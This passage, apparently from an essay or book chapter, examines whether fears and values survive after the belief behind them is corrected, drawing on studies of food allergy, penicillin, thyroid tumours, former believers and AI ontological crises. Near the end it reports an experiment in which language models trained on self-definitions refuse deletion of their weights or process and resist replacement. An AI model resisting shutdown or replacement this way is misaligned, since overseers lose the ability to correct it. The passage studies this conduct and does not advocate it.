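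Emons, van Gunst and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Successful Introduction after a Negative Food Challenge Test*, give the main reasons for the 52 failures.

| Main reason | Failures | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms when the child ate the food at home | 12 | New evidence of danger |
| Aversion to the food | 11 | Lasting disgust, or ordinary taste |
| The child's fear of a reaction | 7 | Surviving fear, or doubt about the test |
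| Habit of avoiding the food | 6 | Routine, with or without fear |
| The parents' fear of a reaction | 5 | Surviving fear, or doubt about the test |
| Symptoms during the test | 2 | Doubt about the test |
| Other or unknown | 9 | Unclear |

Fear was the main reason for 12 of the failures, or about 6 percent of all 186 tests. Some of these families may have doubted the result, since 4 percent of parents still believed the test had been positive. But each family gave only one main reason, so fear may also have contributed to some of the failures attributed to habit or aversion.

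The families whose children had symptoms at home had a better reason to stop. In the hospital test, a child ate the equivalent of about three peanuts or a third of an egg in total, so a child who then ate a whole egg at home was trying an amount nobody had shown to be safe.

Aversion is harder to interpret, because many children who have never had an allergy also dislike eggs. A child who has learned for years that egg is dangerous may come to find it disgusting, and the disgust may remain after the danger has gone. *Egg Reintroduction Following Oral Food Challenge in Japanese Children* (Masumi, Takemura and colleagues, 2021) followed up 72 young children who had passed a test with about one egg. One to three years later, 62 of them were eating eggs normally. Of the other ten families, six gave preference as the reason, three reported symptoms at home, and one gave another reason.

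Masumi and colleagues also asked caregivers to rate how anxious they had been before and after the test. The typical caregiver's anxiety had fallen by about four fifths. It had fallen by that much or less in nine of the ten families that did not reintroduce eggs, compared with 28 of the 62 that did. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of not reintroducing eggs were 9.4 times as high in families where anxiety had fallen less, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 86. The caregivers gave both ratings from memory, and a child who refuses eggs may keep a parent worried.

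### Why some families manage it

Emons and colleagues tried to improve the results at the Rotterdam hospital. They gave 104 new families a written plan for introducing the food step by step, a diary of what the child ate, and follow-up calls. The share of families that fully introduced the food rose from 56 to 82 percent, and the share that failed fell from 28 to 8 percent.

The researchers did not assign families to the new programme at random, and the children in it were younger than those in the earlier group. The hospital's peanut test had also changed. Children who passed now ate the equivalent of about seven peanuts instead of three, so their families had stronger evidence that the food was safe.

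Even if the guidance caused the improvement, it could have worked in several ways. It may have convinced doubtful parents that the test result was right, or helped them find products that a fussy child would eat. It also led children to eat the food repeatedly without harm, which is how a stored fear should fade. In the original study, children who started within a week of the test were the most likely to succeed. Early practice may have helped them, but confident families probably also started sooner.

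Unlike an announcement that shocks are over, the hospital test provides this kind of practice, because the patient eats the food several times and nothing happens. At the learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier example, six safe doses would remove about 74 percent of a stored value. We therefore cannot tell from the change in feeling after a negative test how much of the fear depended on belief.

For *Confronting fear and uncertainty*, Makatsori and Miles (2026) interviewed 18 adults who had taken food challenges at a British hospital. Eleven had tested negative for every food, five had reacted, and two had mixed results. Before the test, many had given up restaurants or travel. One woman found it strange to walk around a shop looking for nuts after years of watching for them so she could avoid them.

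Most of those who tested negative said their fear gave way to pleasure. One was soon eating almonds, cashews and pesto, foods she had avoided for 12 years. But a woman with mixed results said she needed months to stop checking every label. When she ate nectarines, she would notice a sensation on her tongue and begin to panic, then remind herself that the hospital tests had shown she could eat them.

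This panic is a better example of a surviving fear than most of the avoidance in the surveys, because it came while she was eating a food she had accepted was safe. It faded when she recalled the evidence, so it may also have been a brief lapse of belief. Since she was still allergic to other foods, it made sense to pay attention to odd sensations.

Makatsori and Miles interviewed only people who had taken the test, which leaves out anyone too frightened to try. They also cite a study of adolescents who had tested negative for milk, egg or cod. Some kept avoiding the food because they disliked it or still felt unable to eat it.

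### Penicillin after the allergy label has gone

Avoiding a drug is harder to interpret than avoiding a food, because most people take penicillin only when they are ill and a doctor prescribes it. In *Beyond delabeling*, Schichter-Konfino, Sharter Even Tsur and colleagues (2026) studied 305 children referred to an Israeli clinic for suspected penicillin allergy. Nearly all had developed a rash after taking the drug. Viral infections cause many such rashes, and most children labeled allergic to penicillin turn out to tolerate it.

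At the clinic, most of the children took penicillin under supervision, first a tenth of the dose and then the rest. Those who had no reaction kept taking it at home for five days. Of the 243 children who tolerated both stages, the researchers later asked the caregivers of 240 whether the child had used penicillin again. 153 (63.7 percent) had, none with an allergic reaction, and 87 (36.3 percent) had no recorded use.

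Of the 87 children (36.3 percent) who did not take penicillin, Schichter-Konfino and colleagues know the reason for only 17. Eleven of those 17 had not needed an antibiotic. For the other six, the reason was a worried parent, a misunderstanding or a hesitant clinician. The 36.3 percent should therefore not be read as the share of families whose fear outlived the label, although one of the paper's tables lists all 87 children as having "avoided" penicillin.

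The table shows how much the answer depends on the 70 children with no recorded reason.

| Assumption about the 70 children | Children affected by worry, misunderstanding or hesitation | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|
| None were affected | 6 | 2.5% |
| The same proportion as among the 17 | About 31 | 13% |
| All were affected | 76 | 32% |

Even these figures overstate fear, because they include misunderstandings and clinicians' decisions. The middle estimate also assumes that the 17 families were typical, which is unknown.

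Children who had used penicillin again were younger, which may be because young children get more ear infections and so need it more often. Children tested longer ago were less likely to have used it again, even after adjustment for age. Need alone explains this less easily, since they had had more time to fall ill. Perhaps their families had forgotten the result or had received less clear advice in the clinic's earlier years.

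Another 26 children passed the supervised test but did not complete the five-day course at home. The researchers could follow up only 12 of them, and only one had used penicillin since. Completing the course might have reassured these families, but families who skip it may already be more worried than others.

The result depends heavily on what researchers ask. Schichter-Konfino and colleagues compare their figures with those from several other studies. About a year after losing the label, only 36 percent of the American children studied by Vyles and colleagues had been prescribed penicillin or a related drug. In a Greek study by Kitsos and colleagues, 76 percent of patients had used the suspected antibiotic again within five years. A longer follow-up gives patients more chances to need the drug, so these two figures do not show that American families were more afraid.

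Pinto and colleagues came closer to measuring reluctance, because they asked Australian adults what they would do. Of 59 people, 28 had received a penicillin-type antibiotic in the year or so since their test. But 43 said they would accept one in future, and only eight said they would not. Their answers suggest that closer to 14 percent were still afraid, though some of those eight may have doubted the test. Counting everyone who had not been prescribed one as still afraid would have given 53 percent.

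A label can also survive in medical records, where it doesn't depend on the patient's feelings. In another Israeli study, by Lachover-Roth and colleagues, 70 percent of patients had used penicillin after a negative test, but about half still had a penicillin allergy listed in their electronic medical records. A doctor who sees that entry may prescribe another drug to a patient who would willingly take penicillin.

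### A cancer that stopped being cancer

In 2016, an international group of doctors reclassified a type of thyroid tumour. The encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma had the cell nuclei of a cancer, but often showed no sign of invading the tissue around it. Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016), in *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, asked 24 pathologists to review such tumours from 13 hospitals and other institutions.

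The 109 patients whose tumours had not invaded were all alive with no evidence of disease after 10 to 26 years. None had received radioactive iodine, a common treatment for thyroid cancer, and 67 had lost only part of the thyroid. Among 101 patients whose tumours had invaded, 12 had a later problem, and two died of the disease. Nikiforov and colleagues therefore renamed the noninvasive kind "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP, dropping the word "carcinoma" to spare patients both the stigma of cancer and unnecessary treatment.

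Earlier patients may not have been wrong to think they had cancer. Nikiforov told the magazine *CAP Today* that the criteria had changed and that the old diagnosis had not been an error (Titus 2016). Guy Maytal, a psychiatrist in the group, said that earlier patients had received a diagnosis of cancer "and that's what they had." On this view, the news is unlike learning that a supposed snake was always a lizard, because the doctors had changed what counts as cancer.

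Some patients saw the reclassification differently. Titus reports that one pathologist had already heard from people who were convinced that doctors had misdiagnosed and overtreated them. But a patient who had not yet had further treatment was "thrilled" to have a good reason to avoid it.

Mindlis, Kop and colleagues (2023), in *Your cancer is no longer considered cancer*, explored this reaction by interviewing nine women who had survived other kinds of thyroid cancer. They chose these women to avoid upsetting patients whose own tumours might actually be reclassified. Each woman read an imaginary letter in which her doctor told her that her cancer no longer counted as cancer. Unlike most people in trials of diagnostic wording, these women had lived with the word "cancer" for years.

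All but two showed anxiety as they discussed the letter, and only two expressed relief. It would be a mistake to conclude that seven women still feared a tumour they now considered harmless. The quotations that Mindlis and colleagues publish are mostly about the treatment:

- One woman wondered whether unnecessary surgery had caused her calcium levels to drop, and feared that she might break bones as a result.
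- Another worried that radioactive iodine had raised her risk of other cancers.
- A third had accepted a lifetime of monitoring and daily medicine, and asked what else was going to change.

These worries are new and follow from the revised belief. A woman who thinks her tumour was dangerous can regard the harm from treatment as necessary to keep her alive. Once she thinks the tumour was harmless, the same harm seems to have been for nothing. Learning that a tumour is less dangerous can therefore make a person feel worse about the whole illness, even if her fear of the tumour disappears.

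Relief was also a response to the new belief. One of the two relieved women had often thought about her risk of a second cancer and whether her children might inherit a risk. The news gave her less reason to worry about either. She also said she would still have chosen surgery, because she preferred not to take chances. This may reflect a fear that reclassification did not remove, but a cautious person might choose surgery for any tumour with a small remaining risk.

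Some patients may also have stayed afraid because they did not accept the new category. All nine women had difficulty understanding the reclassification. A 61-year-old asked how a test could have shown cancer cells in 2012 if there were none in 2016. Her question was reasonable, because the reclassification renamed the cells without changing them. A patient who thinks doctors may change their minds again has grounds to keep worrying.

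In *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm*, a study of 1,185 patients from 22 surgical centres, about one in twenty people with the reclassified tumour (NIFTP) also had a thyroid cancer elsewhere in the gland, usually one centimetre across or smaller. A patient could therefore fully accept that NIFTP is not cancer and still want her doctor to check the rest of her thyroid.

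The interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, because there were only nine women, most of them well educated, and the letter was imaginary. To find out whether fear of the tumour survives, researchers would need to follow patients whose own tumours are reclassified and ask them separately about fear that the tumour will return, regret about treatment, and trust in the new classification. If a patient trusts the classification and still dreads the tumour's return, her fear has outlasted the concept of cancer that caused it.

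### What remains after people leave a religion

A person who loses their faith may conclude that the concept of God, which was central to their life, refers to nothing. In that case, losing faith resembles an ontological crisis. Psychologists have asked whether such people keep some of the values they held as believers, and call what remains "religious residue".

In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021) compared people who currently identified with a religion, people who once had, and people who never had, using samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and New Zealand. The first study had 3,071 participants, and a preregistered replication had 1,626. Formerly religious people differed from both other groups in how they thought, felt and behaved, and tended to fall between them. A third study, with 31,604 participants, found that people who stopped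 identifying with a religion were still relatively likely to help others, for example by volunteering.

We would expect this pattern if people kept a value after giving up the belief behind it, but at least four other explanations could each account for part of it.

People who leave a religion may have been less devout than others to begin with. If so, their behaviour could fall between that of religious people and that of people who were never religious, even if leaving changed nothing. Studies that follow the same people over time reduce this problem by comparing each person's behaviour before and after leaving.

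Upbringing can also give a person reasons to be generous besides faith. A child in a religious family may learn to help neighbours because her parents do it and she sees the good it does. If she later stops believing in God, she still has those reasons, so her generosity would survive, much as a dislike of the way slow worms move would survive learning that they are not snakes.

Former believers often still have religious relatives and friends. Someone may go on volunteering at a church food bank because her friends work there, or attend a service to please her mother. These activities have a present purpose, and a value computed from that purpose would be positive whether or not God exists.

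The last explanation is that some former believers may still partly believe. People can stop calling themselves Catholic without deciding that there is no God. The studies sorted participants by religious identity, so the group of former believers may include many who still pray or are unsure whether God exists. Their warm feelings towards God could reflect what they still believe.

In *Religious Identity and Morality*, Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in moral values, using a framework that divides moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Former believers again kept some of the moral outlook of believers, and this residue appeared to fade with time after they left.

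The learning rule for stored values predicts a gradual decline, but so do the alternatives, because ties to a congregation weaken over the years and doubts about leaving may fade. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure belief and social ties each time they measure values.

Political orientation does not follow the pattern, which counts against the idea that former believers are halfway between the other groups in every respect. A religious upbringing can shape political views as well as moral ones, so if its effect were general, it should also appear in politics. But political disagreement may be one reason people leave a religion. Those who left would then already have differed politically from those who stayed, which could hide any lasting effect of their upbringing.

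Most of these findings concern habits and attitudes that people may be glad to keep. A fear of hell would be a clearer test, because a former believer has little reason to want it. Researchers would still have to measure belief precisely, because a slight doubt that hell is unreal could explain a strong fear, as slight doubt could with the very painful shocks. Suppose hell has a value of −10,000 on the scale where a shock is −10. For someone who gives hell a probability of only 1 percent, the computed value is 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100, ten times as bad as a certain shock.

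Researchers could ask former believers how likely they think punishment after death is, then measure their startle responses as they read descriptions of it. The comparison group would need to be people who heard the same descriptions in childhood but never believed them. If former believers who put the probability at zero still reacted more strongly than this group, a remaining belief in hell would be unlikely to explain the difference.

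## Artificial agents whose goals outlive their picture of the world, 2011 to 2026

Someone who stops believing in hell can still fear it. But a computer program with an explicit goal can no longer calculate which outcomes are better if its new description of the world leaves out the things its goal mentions. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and proposed a way to resolve it.

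### A goal with missing terms

De Blanc assumes that an agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state the agent's model of the world allows, with higher numbers for better states. A programmer who writes this rule by hand has to understand the model. But an agent that can never improve its model is not very powerful, and once it adopts a better one, the old rule gives no numbers for the new states.

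His example is an agent that models the world using only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but if the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all. The region is as warm as before, but the goal no longer specifies which states count as warm.

This goes further than the information given in the shock experiments, which changed only how likely a shock was. It is as if the new model could not represent shocks at all.

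An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own perceptions, because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when its model of the world changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals also learn partly from rewards in a similar way.

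The drawback is that the goal is no longer about the world. The programmer wanted a warm room, and the thermometer reading only stands in for it. An agent whose only goal is the right reading could hold the thermometer over a candle instead of warming the room.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc keeps the old utility function and translates each new state into old terms. The translation can be uncertain, so it gives a probability for each old state that the new one might match. The utility of a new state is then an average:

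new utility = sum over old states of (probability of a match × old utility)

Suppose a robot stocks an enclosure at a wildlife park with reptiles. In its first model, the enclosure holds either a snake, with a utility of 0, or a lizard, with a utility of 1. In its new model, the enclosure holds an adder, a slow worm or a snake-eyed skink. A slow worm has no legs but can blink. A snake-eyed skink has legs but cannot blink, because a clear scale covers each eye. The table shows two ways of matching these animals to the old categories.

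| New state | Snake / lizard, matched by legs | New utility | Snake / lizard, matched by eyelids | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Slow worm | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Snake-eyed skink | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the slow worm matched by legs, the sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The robot prefers the skink under this translation and the slow worm under the other, although the old goal is the same in both. Zoologists would count both animals as lizards and give each a utility of 1. But if the old model contained nothing about ancestry, it gives no reason to prefer their answer.

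De Blanc chooses the matching probabilities that best preserve predictions. His models have a limited number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to another state and produces a sensor reading. One table for each action gives the probabilities of moving between states, and another table links states to readings.

The method also uses a second translation, from old states to new ones. If both translations are good, either model can replace the other. Translating a new state into old terms, using the old model to predict what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The sensor readings should agree too. De Blanc measures the mismatches in both directions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The best pair of translations is the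 one with the lowest total.

He wanted the result to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the translation should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

The robot's translation therefore depends on what its old categories helped it predict. If "snake" mainly predicted how an animal moves, legs would matter more than eyelids. The method does not factor in why the park wanted lizards.

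### The corridor that grew

De Blanc tested the method on one small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc thinks the agent should now stand at the new right end. Stretching plausibility, he allows that it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it believed. His program started from random translations and improved them by small steps. It settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave these matches:

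| Square in the new corridor | Match in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Square 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Square 2 (0.503) or square 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | Square 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Square 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end, as de Blanc expected. But in the old corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end. If the programmer chose that square because a charger stands three steps from the left wall, the agent should now go to square 4, which has a utility of 0. The old utility function recorded the square but not the programmer's reason for choosing it.

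Translation can also lose much of the information about the middle square. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the two ends, but an agent that starts in the middle of the new corridor and translates its position into the old model and back gives the middle only a 27.6 percent probability. No translation could do very well here, because the old model has no middle square.

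De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and would take too much computation for large ones. It also does not cover agents that receive new sensors or model space as continuous. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### How people seem to manage

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people face the same problem but mostly avoid solving it. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of coins, furniture and people with one of elementary particles. The robot's utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

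Dai pointed out that people's everyday models of the world resemble the robot's first model. They contain oneself, other people and lifeless matter, and a person's pain works like a tag attached to that person. Physics has no such tags, and nobody can say exactly which movements of particles amount to pain.

Yet people who learn physics usually keep their goals. In Dai's view, they still use the everyday model to decide what matters and use physics only to improve certain predictions. A doctor planning radiotherapy for a child thinks about atoms when she calculates the dose, but she can want to prevent the child's suffering without describing it in terms of atoms.

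Dai thought this arrangement clever but doubted that it could last. If minds could be copied or merged, the everyday model would not settle who counts as oneself or how many people there are. He also thought that a principled translation might not exist. He did not consider losing faith a severe crisis of this kind, since a world without gods still contains oneself, other people and matter. If he is right, the values that former believers keep may never have needed much translation.

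The woman in the garden could be using two models in this way, predicting with one that contains a harmless lizard and reacting with one that contains a snake. But the two cannot be completely separate, since people sweated less when their prediction changed in most experiments on instructed extinction.

Dai's readers raised several objections. One was that values never really become undefined, because the brain already takes in the world and produces judgements about it, and physics only describes that process in more detail. Dai replied that such a process would have to cover every possible state of the world, and that nobody knows what it would be. People can usually ignore whether a marble apple is an apple, but not whether something is in pain.

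Another reader thought the problem was too many acceptable translations, not too few. The robot in the wildlife park has this problem, since both of its tables fit the old goal. A third reader saw no such crisis in people's lives today. Dai answered by pointing to disputes over when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally, though people also disagree about these cases for other reasons.

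### Feelings that outlast a concept

Another reply to the whole problem is that people's core values lie in feelings such as being loved, safe or competent, and that people build concepts to predict what will bring about these feelings. When a concept fails, they can build another for the same feeling, so most ontological crises leave the core values unchanged. On this view, the processes that produce the feelings have to stay partly closed off from people's other knowledge, because otherwise people could easily talk themselves into feeling loved by someone who meant them harm.

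This view resembles Öhman and Mineka's fear module and has the same weakness, since knowledge affects at least some feelings, as in the story of the burning houses. It also has the same problem as goals that cover only perceptions. Parents want their child to be safe, not just to feel sure of it, and few would take a drug that made them feel sure while the child was in danger.

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, was less confident that values survive. He argued that human values grow out of rough rules learned for satisfying innate drives, and that these rules rely on messy concepts that tend to break up as people understand the world better. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet, and then find it hard to keep valuing "not betting" for its own sake.

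One of Ngo's readers gave a simpler answer to his example. Buying groceries carries some risk, but it still differs from gambling in how much a person stands to lose or gain. People can adopt a wider technical sense of "bet" and still keep the narrower one.

In a reply to Ngo, Thane Ruthenis argued that real values survive any change of ontology. People did not stop caring about one another when they learned that humans consist of atoms. Ruthenis compared a believer who learns that God does not exist to a child who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. The child still values cake and has only learned that the world contains less of it than he hoped.

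Critics replied that a believer may think other things are good because God exists, whereas nothing else the child values depends on the cake. Another critic described a robot that values only pleasant experiences and discovers that its universe contains none. Ruthenis agreed that this universe would be worthless to the robot but did not think the robot's values had changed.

Ruthenis also suggested that values might be defined as whatever survives such changes. That would make the claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. If the woman stopped fearing slow worms, her fear would not have been a real value, and if she went on fearing them, it would. To test the claim, an experimenter has to measure the fear before the concept changes and again afterwards.

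### What a concept points to

The problem is harder for a machine that is supposed to serve people, because its goal is defined in their concepts while the machine has its own. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes human values as functions of latent variables, which a person infers rather than observes directly. A person infers a tree from the light that reaches the eye, and a friend's happiness from the friend's face and voice.

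Wentworth starts from two facts that are difficult to combine. The first is that people care about how things actually are, not just about their own estimates. Someone who hopes a missing friend is alive wants the friend to be alive, whether or not any news ever comes. The second is that what people care about is described in terms of their own models, which may contain things that don't exist. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do for that person.

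If the machine adopts the person's model, it will make that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may not include the things the person values. The difficulty remains when the person is asked to judge possible futures. Wentworth imagines a machine that asks people to rank pictures of different worlds. People rank a world lower when they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the machine might learn to prefer worlds in which the killing goes unreported.

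He uses "the pointers problem" to mean the task of finding what, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to in the world. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, but some variables probably do have a counterpart. Trees, for example, share a pattern that lets anyone who has examined one make good guesses about the next, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice it.

The ghost example can seem too easy, because a person who wants ghosts to be happy has nothing to worry about if there are none. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, therefore makes ghosts matter more. Suppose that almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, hard work and the ban on killing relatives in those terms. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could:

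- keep these values and drop the explanation;
- drop every value that they used to explain through ghosts, and keep simple pleasures such as beauty and dancing;
- keep the values they would have come to hold anyway, and drop those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

People may not trust their first reaction to a correction, so a machine should not treat that reaction as proof of what they value. For psychologists, this means a feeling measured just after a correction may differ from the one the person would have after thinking it over.

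Demski's other example is depression. People speak of it as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, but many psychologists think it consists of several problems that reinforce each other. A machine that understood each of these problems might have no single variable for depression. It should neither convince people that their depression has gone nor give up its better understanding.

Demski doubts that translating between the two models is the right answer, partly because there may be no good translation. He suggests that the machine should use a model that people would expect to track depression better than they can. People already defer in this way to experts whose training and results they trust. The robot in the wildlife park would then choose between legs and eyelids according to which the park's staff would accept as the better guide to what they meant by "lizard".

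### Concepts that carry over

Wentworth later looked for concepts that are guaranteed to translate from one agent's model to another's. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned different models of the same environment. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent variable can work out the value of hers, whichever variable Bob uses.

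The proof concerns two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, and makes two assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in these two parts. And each agent's latent variable, L, must fully explain the connection between them, so that someone who knows L learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable also meets a second condition, redundancy. It must be possible to work out her variable from either part alone:

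L = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

They call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas that has settled down, measuring either half gives almost the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one half gives almost no further information about the other, provided the two regions are not too close together.

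Alice's variable can be read from either part, so it is information the two parts share. Bob's variable fully explains the connection between the parts, so it must contain all the information they share, including Alice's variable. Conversely, Bob can choose X1 itself as his variable, since knowing X1 leaves nothing more to learn from it about X2. For his variable to contain Alice's even then, hers must be something she can read from X1 alone. The same argument applies to X2.

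Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorems also cover approximate cases. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and notes which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. The same side usually comes up more often in the second 1,000, unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

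The guarantee applies only when natural latents exist, which is not always the case. Even when they do, an agent still has to find out which of the other agent's words refers to which variable. The proof also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two parts, but someone who corrects a mistake usually changes their predictions. The woman's new concept no longer predicts a dangerous bite, so the theorem does not apply to a fear that depends on bites. The old and new models may still make the same predictions about how the front and back halves of the animal look, so a concept based on its shape could carry over.

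The theorem also does not determine what an agent should value. It can show that "temperature" has a counterpart in a new theory of physics, but someone still has to decide whether the old goal should apply to that counterpart.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises Wentworth and Lorell's choice of examples because they often discuss gases, dogs, trees and coins, but very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, which matter more in debates about human values. The essay proposes testing the mathematics on a list of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A reader comments that chairs may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A concept that depends on use could be hard to recover from the structure of the objects alone.

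### Changing what a language model means by "I"

Researchers can test some of these ideas in language models by altering a concept in training and then comparing the model's choices with those of an unaltered copy. The closest experiment appears to be in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which changed what five openly available models meant by "I".

Each model learned one of five definitions of itself from 1,200 short dialogues. The definitions identified the model with its weights (the numbers set by training), the process now running, its whole family of versions, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues also described when that self would end. For example, a model defined as its weights would end when no copy of them existed anywhere. Hao and Ho filtered out any dialogue that expressed a preference, an intention or a judgement that something was good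 or bad.

They then gave each model a proposal to end one of these five things, for example by deleting every copy of the weights, and leave the other four unchanged. Under the proposal, performance and cost would stay the same. Models rejected the proposal more often when it would end the thing they had learned to call "I". In other tests, they told the models that an identical copy was running elsewhere, or asked them to decide whether to let a copy or an unrelated model replace them. The table gives averages over the five models.

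| What "I" meant | Change in rejecting its end (percentage points) | Called an identical copy "me" | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No added definition | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |

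The models' choices followed the definition closely. Those that identified with their weights usually refused to let anyone delete every copy, but usually accepted deletion when an identical copy would continue. Those that identified with the running process refused in both cases, since that process would end either way.

The training made the models more protective of what they now meant by "I" and mostly less protective of other things. When a proposal would end something other than the model's own "I", the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. Models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to reject proposals to end each of the other four things.

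The dialogues contained no preferences, so the protective choices must have drawn on something the models had already learned. They may have picked up from human writing that it is bad for oneself to end, then applied this to whatever "I" now meant. A computed value would behave this way. But the definitions used the word "end", which may have suggested that there was something to protect.

The experiment does not show what happens to a value when the concept it attaches to turns out to be wrong. The models had no clear earlier definition of "I" to give up, and they learned the new one from many examples rather than from a correction. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and the models chose between options in imaginary situations. To test whether a value survives, researchers could first train a model to identify with its weights, then retrain it to identify with its family, and see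 whether it still protects the weights more than a model that learned only the second definition.

### Redefined words and trained preferences

Other recent experiments change the meaning of a word within a single prompt and measure how a model uses the word, not what it prefers. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), models read that "letter" means "mouse" and then completed a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, such instructions raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered the probability of the ordinary answer from 18 to 2 percent.

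A word's old meaning can still interfere after the word is redefined. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) told models that "doctor" means "forest" and measured how strongly they favoured "forest" over "hospital", a word usually associated with "doctor". In a control prompt, a word with few associations replaced "doctor". Each of the 11 models favoured "forest" less strongly, on average, when the redefined word was "doctor". In three of the four kinds of redefinition, the interference was greater when the model initially preferred the familiar word more strongly. Labelling a bottle of sugar "sodium cyanide" had a similar effect on people, although Wang measured word associations, not reluctance to drink.

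Training can also attach value to a word. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes 50 models, each of which learned to choose one particular word over three or four random alternatives. The paper interprets a pattern of internal activity, identified before this training, as a general measure of value. After training, the preferred word scored higher on this measure, even in ordinary sentences, although the models were not trained on the measure itself.

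Nobody seems to have combined these methods to test whether a trained preference follows a corrected concept. In such a test, the model would need to have a reason for its preference that the correction can remove. If a model were trained only to choose the word "letter" and then told that "letter" means "mouse", it would be right to go on choosing the word, because the task never depended on what the word meant.

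In a better test, researchers could train a model to choose machine parts from a catalogue with two invented brands. Parts of one brand would last and parts of the other would soon break, so the model would learn to prefer the first. Researchers would then tell it that the catalogue had listed the wrong brand for certain parts, and that the parts themselves had not changed. They would tell a control model that the catalogue had listed the wrong country of origin for the same parts.

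The researchers would record the model's choices and the internal value of each part before giving the model any new results. If the model chose correctly at once, but a part that had often appeared under its old brand kept its old internal value, the pattern would resemble that of people who no longer expected a shock but still blinked harder at the old signal.
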